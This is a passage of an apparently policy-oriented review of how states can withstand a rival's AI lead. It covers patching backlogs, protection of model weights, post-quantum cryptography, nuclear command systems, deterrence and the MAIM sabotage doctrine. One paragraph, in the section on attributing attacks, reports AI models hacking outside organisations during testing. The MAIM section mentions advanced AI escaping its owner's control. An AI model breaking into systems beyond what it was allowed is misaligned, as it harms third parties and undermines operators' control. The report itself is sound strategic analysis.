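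The shortage is mainly of people. Anthropic said in October that it had checked by hand only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. When it sends out unchecked reports, the maintainers have to sort them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool cURL, went through 34 such reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. A government that wants faster repairs might therefore get more from paying maintainers than from paying for another search for flaws.

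Even a finished patch doesn't protect hospitals and power companies until they install it, and in the meantime attackers can study it to find the flaw. The backlog isn't a disaster yet, since attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws so far, according to VulnCheck. But that is limited reassurance about a hostile state, which would have good reason to save its best flaws for a war.

### AI data centres and model weights

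A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them and has suitable chips can run the model without paying to train it. A saboteur might instead cut a data centre's power, destroy its chips or quietly corrupt the training data.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of protecting AI. Two of the ten they judged most important, confidential computing and a tamper-resistant "weight module", would make model weights harder to steal. Computers normally decrypt data to work on it, which exposes the data to anyone who controls the machine. Confidential computing does the work in a sealed part of the hardware that even the data centre's administrators can't read. A weight module would go further by keeping the weights in special hardware designed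 to resist extraction.

Neither would stop a rival from distilling the protected model through an ordinary paid account. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and, as they disclose, could profit from their recommendations. That is a reason to be cautious about the high priority they give to audits and testing, but the case for protecting weights doesn't depend on it.

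Storing copies of a model's weights at several sites helps against sabotage but makes theft easier. Suppose each site has a 10% chance of being destroyed in a war and a 2% chance that a spy copies the weights there. Using three independent sites instead of one cuts the chance of losing every copy from 10% to 0.1%, but raises the chance of at least one theft from 2% to about 6%. A developer can avoid most of this added risk by keeping the extra copies encrypted and offline and storing the keys elsewhere.

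A saved copy of the weights is useless without a data centre to run it. Large electrical transformers can take two years or more to arrive, and nobody can replace thousands of advanced chips in a week. Keeping a spare data centre idle would be extremely expensive. A more realistic plan is to decide in advance which commercial work the surviving centres would stop to make room for the most important jobs. Interrupted training is easier to recover, because developers regularly save their progress and can resume from the last good copy.

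Corrupted training data is harder to deal with, since the backups may be corrupted too. The developer would have to go back to a version from before the attack. If that version is six months old, the saboteur has set the country back six months, which is about the whole American lead by many estimates.

A trailing state has fewer data centres, so losing one would do it more harm. But China's best models are mostly downloadable, so copies exist all over the world and nobody needs to steal them, though a rival can also study them for weaknesses.

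### Civilian infrastructure

On 2 December 2026, three American agencies called for faster upgrades to the country's digital infrastructure before powerful AI spreads to criminals and adversaries. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that their statement covers technology, communications, finance, energy and health care, but gives no technical requirements or timetable. Past attacks are therefore a better guide to what works.

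In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours, although the control computers took far longer to repair. The grid could recover quickly because it still had manual controls and people who knew how to use them. Keeping that manual fallback costs more in a normal year than running a fully automated grid.

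In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya wiped computers across the shipping company Maersk. The company had backups of most of its data, but the attack destroyed almost every copy of the directory that controls access to its network. The copies stayed online to update one another automatically, but one in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it. Maersk then reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Its recovery depended partly on luck, but any utility can get the same protection deliberately by keeping a recent copy of its directory offline.

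Both victims could concentrate their best people on one emergency, but an attacker with a large AI lead might hit many organisations at once. Suppose 50 water companies need outside help, each repair takes three days and the country has ten expert teams. The last companies would be restored after 15 days instead of three. Governments can train more people to shorten the queue and decide who gets help first, but they would be paying for teams that have little to do in most years.

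### When does resilience give a country an advantage?

If resilience also helps a country compete, as Jackson argues, its cost should be weighed against that benefit. He starts from Charles Perrow's theory that serious failures, or "normal accidents", are inevitable in systems with many closely linked parts. AI could make such failures routine. Jackson points out that American, Chinese and European AI strategies all discuss risk, but none treats managing it as a source of national advantage.

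He describes four futures, using fire as a metaphor for AI accidents. He then imagines that the runner-up gets advanced AI later but has 5% lower accident costs than the winner. The table applies that 5% to invented costs. As in the earlier example, AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the runner-up starts two years late.

| Jackson's scenario | Winner's yearly accident costs | Winner's yearly net gain | Runner-up's yearly net gain | When the runner-up overtakes |
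|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional small fires | 10 | 90 | 90.5 | After 362 years |
| Larger or more frequent fires | 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After about 6 years |
| Wildfire | 103 | −3 | 2.2 | Ahead from the start |
| Firestorm | 150 | −50 | −42.5 | Ahead from the start |

A small advantage in resilience therefore determines who wins only if AI does at least nearly as much harm as good. Jackson himself describes the accidents so far as relatively minor and mostly confined to whoever caused them, which fits the mildest scenario. In that scenario, the winner's head start is practically permanent, and resilience is better thought of as insurance.

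In the two worst scenarios, the table understates the harm to the runner-up because it leaves out the effects of the winner's accidents abroad. Jackson expects those accidents to spread across borders and harm even countries with no advanced AI of their own. He therefore thinks resilience may matter even more to countries that never joined the race. However, those countries can learn from the leaders' accidents and have no debts from the race.

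### Conventional military networks

Armed forces protect their networks by dividing them into compartments, so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the rest. They also give units several ways to communicate, in a fixed order of preference, and train them to keep working when satellites fail. The US Naval Academy, for instance, resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015.

Russia's attack on the satellite company Viasat shows how slow recovery can be without such alternatives. About an hour before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, hackers wiped the memory of tens of thousands of satellite modems, some of which Ukrainian forces used. Ukrainian units with other links could carry on, but anyone who relied on the modems had to wait for a replacement, and Viasat had to ship tens of thousands of them.

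Compartments have a military drawback too. AI is most useful to commanders when it can combine information from many units and sensors, and each barrier between networks slows this. Compartments also do little against false information from a trusted source, such as a friendly drone that has misidentified a decoy as a tank.

Generous and colleagues think a deeper problem is that AI has made military forecasts much less reliable. Planners choose weapons by estimating what science will let their enemies do over the next few decades. At the rate of progress before AI, predictions of protein structures would not have reached their present accuracy until the 2070s, and a 45,000-fold speed-up in weather simulation would not have come until 2045.

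AI also makes long shots more worth trying. In one example, six specialists might cost a million dollars for one promising new idea for breaking a code, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At about 30 cents an idea, the agents are the better buy even if each of their ideas is three million times less likely to work. This holds only where testing an idea costs little. A computer can show in seconds that a new code-breaking method fails, but testing a new aircraft requires flying it.

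They want the American nuclear weapons laboratories to build an "AI Factory for Defense Science", where many AI agents would search for new weapons and weaknesses before an enemy found them. They work at or with one of those laboratories, so they have a stake in the proposal. As of November 2025, they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. But code-breaking was a good example to choose.

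### A surprise in cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line, and lets a device check that a software update or an order came from the right sender. The older methods, RSA and elliptic curves, rely on problems that a large quantum computer could solve, although nobody has built one large enough. In August 2024 the American standards agency NIST published three replacements. Two, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

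On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers about lattice problems, reporting results that an unreleased Claude model had found. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, explains that three support the security of lattice methods. The fourth describes a new attack for a quantum computer. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, so as the problem gets larger, the work it needs eventually grows much more slowly than for the best earlier attacks.

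An attack like this can still be useless in practice. As an invented example, suppose that attacking a problem of size *n* takes 2ˣ steps, where *x* = *n*/4 for the old method and *x* = (log₂ *n*)³ for the new one. At *n* = 512, the old method takes 2¹²⁸ steps, already too many to carry out, and the new one takes 2⁷²⁹. At *n* = 16,384, the new method is vastly faster, but nobody uses keys that large.

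The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, reached a similar conclusion about the real attack. At the sizes in NIST's standards, it would need far more computing than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The current standards therefore stand, but the group warned that delaying the move to them would leave people relying on RSA and elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break much more easily. NIST (2026) replied on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

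The result still weakened the case for relying on lattices alone. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had less long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, the efficient kind that both standards use. The reviewers accepted that improvements to the attack could change their assessment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that they recommended combining schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. NIST already has one signature scheme that doesn't use lattices, SLH-DSA.

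Replacing quantum-vulnerable cryptography will take years, even though the new standards exist. American agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until the end of 2031 to change signatures, and until 2035 to convert most of the rest. NIST set out its approach in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, by Moody, Perlner and colleagues, in October 2026. Six weeks later it was preparing a faster timetable but has given no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

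Much of the delay comes from not knowing where the old methods are. An organisation may have to find and update hundreds of devices and programs that each have their own cryptography. Some devices can't be updated at all. The National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December that the cryptography a device uses to check its own basic software may be difficult to update during the device's lifetime. In guidance that covers military command and control, the NSA tells owners to plan for replacing hardware where necessary, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. It also wants new equipment to have enough spare memory and processing power for future methods. The spare capacity costs a little more at the start but could avoid the need to buy a whole new device later.

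A weakness is much easier to deal with if it is found before anyone depends on the method. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. HAWK was not in use, so nobody had to replace anything.

The lattice episode happened under unusually good conditions. The discoverer wanted to help, the attack didn't work in practice, and outside cryptographers and the US government saw drafts before publication. A rival that found a practical attack would keep it secret and read its enemies' messages for as long as it could. It could also store encrypted messages now and read them later, which no replacement can undo. If messages must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years and a rival will be able to break the old method in *z* years, some secrets are exposed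 when

*x* + *y* > *z*,

a rule that comes from the cryptographer Michele Mosca. A list of agents that must stay secret for 20 years is at risk from any break within 25 years if replacement takes five.

A small AI lead already gives the United States an advantage here. The agencies' joint statement of 2 December says that American companies have recently disclosed other discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use, but it doesn't name the systems. The commentator thezvi notes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that Google and Mozilla announced the next day that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve standard. American officials know what to replace first, while Chinese and Russian officials can only guess from clues like these. A trailing state may have to replace every system it doubts, which is slower and costs more.

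### Nuclear command and control

Engineers can restore a power grid over several days, but a launch order can't wait that long. Recovery for NC3 therefore has to mean switching to a backup system that is already running or to a procedure people can carry out by hand.

Isolation from other networks is the first protection. A country can combine air gaps with one-way links, whose hardware prevents traffic from coming back. A warning centre could then share what its sensors detect without giving an intruder a way in. But technicians have to carry software updates to isolated machines by hand, so fixes arrive late, which matters more when AI is finding flaws quickly. Isolation also doesn't protect against a dishonest insider, a part that a supplier has tampered with or false signals that reach the sensors.

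Independent communication paths protect against the loss of any single link. In October 2010 a hardware fault left American launch crews in Wyoming out of contact with 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour. The Air Force can also send launch commands to those missiles from aircraft, so the president could still have launched them.

Extra links add much less protection if they share a weakness. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of cutting each of four links. If the links fail independently, the chance of losing all four is only 0.16%. If there is also a 5% chance that the attacker has broken the cryptography all four depend on, the chance of losing them all rises to about 5%, and a fifth or sixth link would hardly reduce it. Using a different kind of cryptography on at least one link would help more.

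Manual procedures are the last resort. Officers can check the original sensors, as they did in 1979, pass orders by voice and verify them with printed codes. The sender and recipient get these codes in advance, so they would still work even if public-key cryptography were completely broken. But people have to deliver, guard and replace the codes, and a spy who copies a set defeats them. Manual procedures are also slower and need regular practice. They should require as many people as the normal procedure does, or a measure meant to protect the ability to retaliate would make an unauthorised launch easier.

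Generous and colleagues doubt that the United States could change its nuclear forces quickly enough to stay ahead of weaknesses that AI might find. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. The first Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, is due for completion in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. They think it safer to prepare many different ways to retaliate, including some that the country has developed but never deployed, so that one discovery couldn't defeat them all. They admit that this could start an arms race. Using varied communication links would provide some of the same protection and threaten a rival much less, because the links can't destroy its missiles.

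Links are also easier to replace than submarines. But an upgrade can be faulty, and a rival that noticed several links going silent during a crisis might think an attack was coming. Engineers can limit both dangers by working in peacetime, changing one path at a time, and keeping the old equipment running until the new equipment passes its tests. If a government learned during a crisis that a rival had broken one of its codes, it would usually do better to fall back on printed codes than to rush in new equipment.

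## Can threats of retaliation stop the leader from exploiting its advantage?

Hardening and recovery can't protect everything, so a state that has fallen behind in AI may also need to deter its rival from attacking what remains exposed. It can threaten to retaliate if the rival exploits its lead. Such a threat is easy to believe when it comes from a nuclear power whose survival is at stake, but the leader may want something much smaller, which would make the threat harder to believe.

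### Wrestling matches and auctions

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares conflicts before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, because a bigger, stronger state could win even if it cared less about the dispute. He argues that an intense conflict between states that can destroy each other's cities is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few nuclear weapons. A side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares affects the result at least as much as its conventional strength does.

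His main example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Now an invader would risk losing cities to a leader who expected to lose everything anyway, and Kim Jong Un probably cares more about keeping power than his enemies care about removing him. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet can do little to coerce it on the issues it cares about most. It isn't clear what would change if AI raised that ratio to 5,000.

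A simple calculation shows how the auction works. Suppose a state gains *v* if it wins a dispute, nothing if it backs down, and loses *C* in a nuclear war. It should be willing to hold out as long as the risk of war is below

*v* / (*v* + *C*).

The values below are invented, with *C* at 1,000 for both sides.

| What the leader wants | Value to the weaker state | Most risk it would accept | Value to the leader | Most risk it would accept |
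|---|---|---|---|---|
| To overthrow the weaker state's government | 1,000 | 50% | 10 | 1% |
| A disputed province | 50 | 4.8% | 10 | 1% |
| A remote island | 5 | 0.5% | 10 | 1% |

The weaker state would accept more risk than the leader in the first two disputes, so it would prevail in those but lose the third. Military strength matters here only if it reduces the leader's expected losses. If AI helped the leader destroy or intercept most of its rival's weapons, reducing the leader's *C* to 100, the leader would accept a risk of up to 9%. It could then win the province, but it would still be far from willing to take the risk of overthrowing the government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly concludes that a decisive advantage would require cutting the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. It adds that a threatened government might accept a risk of nuclear war to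 protect its sovereignty.

Nuclear weapons can't fully explain North Korea's survival, because the country survived from 1953 until its first nuclear test in 2006 with an alliance with China and artillery within range of Seoul. Iran had no nuclear weapons when the United States attacked it in 2026 and struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly with the help of AI, according to Millennium Post's *Future of Warfare*. The two countries differ in many other ways, but the contrast fits Fearon's argument.

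Real governments also have to guess each other's limits. Fearon thinks nuclear war becomes more likely when both sides care intensely about the outcome, and gives Taiwan as one example. In a crisis there, Beijing and Washington might each believe the other would back down first.

### Below the nuclear threshold

Mueller is certain that some attacks are too limited or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response. Nobody, perhaps not even the victim, knows exactly where the threshold lies. History suggests it is fairly high. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, and Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024, but Britain and Russia both fought back with conventional forces.

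Fearon accepts that the first country to exploit AGI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory, even from a nuclear power. Azerbaijan gained a similar advantage from drones when it fought for Nagorno-Karabakh. If the leader moves quickly, the victim has to choose between accepting the loss and starting a larger war to reverse it. Troops and missiles that can contest the territory from the first day therefore deter better than a nuclear threat few would believe. Fearon expects AGI to favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground. This danger may therefore be greatest early in a lead.

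Whether a threat of nuclear retaliation could deter a disabling cyberattack depends on the target. Few would believe a threat of nuclear war over a one-day power cut, but the threat is more believable if the attack hits the systems that carry launch orders. The 2018 American and 2020 Russian nuclear policies both left open a nuclear response to such an attack. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, which officially rules out a nuclear response to any cyber or conventional attack. If Washington doubts that promise, this may help deter an attack on China's command system, but it also makes the promise less reassuring.

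Fearon describes a more ambitious cyber campaign in which the leader removes every intruder from its own networks while disabling its rival's military systems. He isn't sure this is possible, but it could greatly strengthen a conventional attack for a time. The rival's army might then be losing without any single event that seemed to justify nuclear escalation.

Nuclear threats are even less useful against economic coercion. Townhall's *Trump Admin Slams the Door on China's AI Loophole* (2026) describes a recent example, an American rule that limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. A Chinese threat to start a nuclear war over such a rule would not be credible, but China can retaliate economically. In October 2025, after the United States widened its export restrictions, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which American manufacturers need. Within weeks,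 each side agreed to suspend its new measures for a year. The country that was behind in AI had retaliated successfully, though this did not prevent the rule on rented computing power a year later.

Slow gains may be the hardest to deter because there may be nothing to retaliate against. Suppose AI raises the leader's economic growth to 8% a year while its rival grows at 3%. After about 15 years, the leader's economy will have doubled relative to its rival's without any attack. Schelling described a more deliberate version, "salami tactics", in which an aggressor takes slices that are each too small to fight over. If a state would risk nuclear war only over a single loss of 30 or more, the leader could take ten slices worth 5 each, for a total of 50, without crossing that threshold.

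A leader may struggle to turn wealth from AI into power over other states. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American defence research institute CNAS, argues that a state with AGI would have to find cost-effective ways to use it, and that this might sometimes prove unworkable. Fearon adds that even a state with an enormous economy could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. These arguments are reassuring about conquest, but less so about trade, technical standards or influence over smaller neighbours, where a leader could gain a lot without invading anyone.

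*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to show another limit. A country considering a nuclear first strike has a probability π of disarming its enemy, pays *I* to attack, and suffers damage *D* if it fails. The attack is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

With *I* at 10 and *D* at 1,000, the prize must exceed 1,020 for an attack to be worthwhile when the chance of success is 50%, and 9,100 when it is 10%. Retaliation therefore gives a potential attacker a strong reason to wait. In the model, countries racing to build AGI have no equivalent reason, because a global disaster caused by a rival's system would harm them whether or not they waited. A threat to retaliate can therefore deter a country from using an AI lead without doing much to slow the race for one.

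### Who carried out the attack?

Satellites can detect a missile launch, and scientists can often learn where a nuclear weapon came from by studying its debris. Generous and colleagues warn that AI could lead to new weapons that are very difficult to trace. Tracing attacks is already a problem with cyberattacks. Gekker and colleagues think the US government generally identifies who is behind major operations but has more trouble proving it in public. A small country with few intelligence sources may not even be able to identify the attacker.

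Attackers can also plant false clues. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code resembling that of North Korean hackers. Investigators later traced the attack to Russian military intelligence. If South Korea had retaliated immediately, it might have punished the wrong country.

The less likely a victim is to identify its attacker, the harsher its threats need to be. Suppose an attack would bring the leader a gain of 100. If the victim has an 80% chance of identifying the attacker and a 50% chance of then carrying out its threat, the punishment has to exceed 250 to deter the attack. If AI reduces the chance of identification to 20%, the punishment has to exceed 1,000. But a government will probably be more hesitant to do that much harm. If the chance that it follows through also falls to 20%, the punishment has to exceed 2,500.

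AI creates a further difficulty because a model might launch an attack that nobody ordered. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) reports that OpenAI models broke into the company Hugging Face during testing in July 2026, and that models from Anthropic and Meta have also hacked outside organisations. A victim could correctly trace an intrusion to an American or Chinese laboratory and still not know whether the government had ordered it. A direct line between the two governments would help, though a government that had ordered an attack could still blame its software.

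Mueller argues that attacks small enough to conceal may also do less damage, so a country may be best able to survive the attacks that are hardest to punish. This favours combining retaliation for large attacks with resilience against small ones.

### Choosing a punishment

A state can punish the leader in several ways, and the most destructive punishment is usually the least believable.

| Retaliation | When the threat is most believable | Main weakness | Risk of escalation |
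|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | The state's survival or nuclear forces are in danger | Few would believe it over a limited loss | Extreme |
| Conventional | The leader has seized territory or attacked openly | The leader's forces may be much stronger | High, especially if strikes hit systems that nuclear forces share |
| Cyber | The leader has attacked networks | The leader probably has better defences, and effects are hard to predict | Moderate, but much higher near command systems |
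| Economic | The leader has used sanctions, theft or other non-military pressure | Works slowly, and hurts both economies | Usually low |

A threat is more credible if carrying it out would benefit the state making it anyway. Mueller points out that some retaliation after an attack is in the victim's own interest. An army that destroys the launchers firing at it doesn't need to prove its resolve. Economic penalties can work the same way when they protect an industry the government already wanted to protect.

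Stating the threat clearly can help, but explicit red lines also show the leader how far it can safely go. Mueller adds that American and Russian leaders have often failed to act on such threats in the past decade. AI makes red lines harder to draw because, as Generous and colleagues find, it is unclear how governments would react to attacks on one another's AI infrastructure.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) provides some evidence about what happens when threats lack credibility. In its simulated crises, AI models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Opponents de-escalated in response to only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, and those successes came from players that had already shown they would act. Opponents exploited one model's reputation for restraint. This is weak evidence about human leaders because models don't fear death or face voters, but the results matter more if those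 leaders ask similar models for advice.

Recent wars show that a weaker state can punish a stronger one by attacking its data centres, which are large and can't move. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and falling debris damaged a third in Bahrain. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports that Iran later threatened a $30 billion AI data centre planned for the Emirates. In October, Ukraine struck three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that Russians had trouble sending email and making payments, and that the damaged computers used American chips that Russia can't easily replace.

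A country with an AI lead has more to lose from this kind of exchange. If each side loses half its AI capacity, the leader loses more of the advantage it was trying to exploit. But Iran's ability to retaliate did not prevent the American attack, and Ukraine struck Yandex because Russia had already hit Ukrainian data centres. The strikes show that weaker states can do damage, but they don't show that a leading state will take that damage into account before it acts.

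### A declared AI deterrence policy

The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted placed a national AI deterrence strategy among their ten most important priorities for AI security. Under the proposal, the United States would commit itself to responses such as sanctions if another state stole model weights, sabotaged AI infrastructure or coerced American AI companies. The strategy would have two parts:

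- a detailed and largely classified framework, which would help government agencies choose a proportionate response to each kind of attack;
- a short public declaration, deliberately less specific, to make adversaries expect consequences.

The split sensibly addresses the problem with red lines because officials could plan in detail without telling an attacker exactly what it could do without provoking retaliation. However, naming some AI assets as strategic might draw attention to their value and vulnerability. Companies own most of those assets, so the government would have to agree with them on who protects what. No office was in charge of this work when Gekker and colleagues wrote.

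The proposal would protect a leader's technology from theft and sabotage. A state that had fallen behind would instead need a policy that named the *uses* of AI it would punish, such as an attack on its nuclear command system. No government seems to have published such a policy.

The United States has published parts of a retaliation policy. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), released in March, promises not to "confine our responses to the 'cyber' realm". That would cover an attack that used AI, but the strategy is about cyber threats in general. In *Trump's Cyber Strategy*, Fattahi (2026) shares Humpal and colleagues' concern that the government has cut the capacity it needs to carry out the strategy.

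Washington has been more specific about copying. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that in April the White House issued a memo accusing foreign entities of distilling American models on a large scale, and a House committee advanced a bill to identify and sanction those responsible. The treasury secretary threatened sanctions in July, according to International Business Times' *American AI Companies Have Accused Chinese Counterparts Of Stealing* (2026). In mid-November Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the bill. A Justice Department task force, announced that month, will coordinate prosecutions for misuse of AI, including by foreign states, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

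A broader policy could still emerge. President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, so its report is due in early 2027. The government may also already have a classified framework, but that can't deter an adversary that doesn't know about it.

### States without nuclear weapons

Fearon's auction offers little to a state that can't threaten nuclear retaliation. Unless it has a nuclear ally, it must rely on conventional strength, where a rival's AI lead could matter a great deal. Such a state can still inflict heavy losses on an attacker with drones and missiles, and a few such states have economic leverage. The Netherlands, for instance, is home to the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. But a supplier can threaten to withhold its products only while it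 remains independent, and a leader in a hurry might seize what it needs or build its own.

Many non-nuclear states rely on an ally to risk nuclear war on their behalf, but the ally cares less about their survival than they do. Charles de Gaulle asked in 1961 whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. In the earlier model, suppose the protector values its ally at 20 and the attacker values conquering it at 30. The protector would accept a nuclear risk of up to 2% and the attacker up to 2.9%, so the guarantee fails. If the protector stations troops there, an attack would also kill its own soldiers. That might raise the value it places on defending the ally to 50 and the risk it would accept to 4.8%. This is one reason the United States keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea.

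The American security guarantee to South Korea and Japan depends on who has the AI lead. If the United States were ahead, both countries would probably be safer from China, but they would also depend more on the United States and could do little if it used its lead to press them on trade or technology. If China were ahead, American leaders might become less willing to take risks for an ally.

A state that stopped trusting its protector might build its own nuclear weapons. That takes years, during which adversaries would be tempted to attack it. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, before Iran had a bomb.

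### What retaliation asks of the nuclear command system

A threat of nuclear retaliation depends on launch orders getting through, so it can't replace the protected links and manual procedures that keep the command system working.

A government needs even more from that system in the auction, because it has to raise its bid gradually. It might put forces on alert or send launchers out of their bases, and later need to call them back. That would be harder if, as Winter-Levy warns, it had cut radio traffic for fear of interception, or if it had delegated launch authority.

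On the four questions, the answers depend on how a state plans to retaliate:

1. **Touching command systems.** Economic retaliation doesn't. Conventional and cyber retaliation can, especially when nuclear and conventional forces share satellites or radars.
2. **Time to decide.** A state that is sure it can respond after an attack has more time. A state that promises to fire on warning, to make its threat more convincing, has less.
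3. **Fear for the ability to retaliate.** Threatening an enemy's economy leaves its deterrent alone. Threatening its launchers gives it a reason to fire first.
4. **AI in launch decisions.** A state may be tempted to automate retaliation to make its threat more believable. Mueller compares this to the strategist Herman Kahn's imaginary doomsday machine.

A trailing state could avoid the worst of these dangers by reserving nuclear threats for attacks on its survival or its nuclear forces, and by keeping its cyber retaliation away from the leader's command networks. It would still need a way to tell the leader about these limits, because the leader might mistake an intrusion into an ordinary military network for the first step towards breaking into a nuclear one.

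## Can threats of sabotage stop a rival from gaining the lead?

Retaliation punishes a rival after it has used its AI lead. A state that expects the lead to become permanent might act earlier, by threatening to sabotage the rival's AI projects unless the rival holds back. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that powerful states will behave this way. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and want governments to accept it and make it safer. Most of the published replies are critical, but several critics also say the paper raises the right problem.

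### How MAIM would work

The argument begins with the fears of the state that is behind. If its rival builds superintelligence and controls it, the rival may gain weapons that nobody can resist. If the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger. Promises would offer little comfort, since nobody could enforce them afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the example of Russia in their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Russia would hardly be reassured by a US promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

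*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human help and each generation designs a better one. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one, so the paper recommends treating the start of one as a bid for dominance.

The trailing state can also interfere with the leader's AI projects. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. Most laboratories have weak security, and their chips come through fragile supply chains. A government considering a bid for dominance should therefore expect its rivals to disrupt the attempt, and might decide not to try.

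*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible responses as a ladder:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, which slows or degrades the project without revealing who did it.
3. Open cyberattacks on the project.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or their power supplies, as a last resort.
5. Wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI.

According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, this standoff probably won't be stable without effort. It recommends that governments explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, so a small act of sabotage doesn't come as a shock, and keep discussing which projects they would find intolerable. It also recommends that companies build data centres far from cities, so an attack would kill few people. Inspections and other forms of transparency would help states tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot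 service. States should also avoid hardening their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation.

The advice about hardening conflicts with the strategies for withstanding a rival's lead, which would protect the same data centres. In a December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney writes that a government that preferred MAIM to an American race for superintelligence might choose not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see into its projects and disrupt them without using missiles. But if Chinese intelligence can get into a laboratory, some criminals probably can too, and *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends keeping dangerous models away from terrorists.

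### Is it like mutual assured destruction?

The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. In an April 2025 essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear retaliation an effective deterrent. They think sabotage of AI clearly lacks four of them and may lack the other three.

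| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger | AI improves gradually, so no single event clearly calls for a response |
| The victim can see the attack coming | Rivals may not see a project, or may misjudge what it can do |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could help attackers to imitate somebody else |
| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Nobody knows what advanced AI attacks could disable |
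| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | The victim may rebuild its data centres or move its work elsewhere |
| The weapons don't act on their own | Advanced AI might escape its owner's control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think in these terms yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because the comparison with MAD was a teaching aid and MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. States would disrupt a project because they saw it as an imminent threat, much as the United States has attacked Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption, but it is closer to prevention, because the sabotage would come before the rival had a superintelligent system to use.

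That reply addresses several rows of the table but gives up the most reassuring part of the comparison. This is why Mazarr charges that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". During the Cold War, a government with secure submarines could wait when a warning was doubtful, but under MAIM a government that waits may lose its only chance to act. Protective measures that made the Cold War safer, such as burying missile silos, could also have the opposite effect under MAIM, because a rival that sees a data centre being buried might decide it has to attack before the work is finished.

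Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states could move to an arrangement they could verify. This is a more modest aim than the Cold War comparison suggests, but it is unclear whether MAIM would last that long.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

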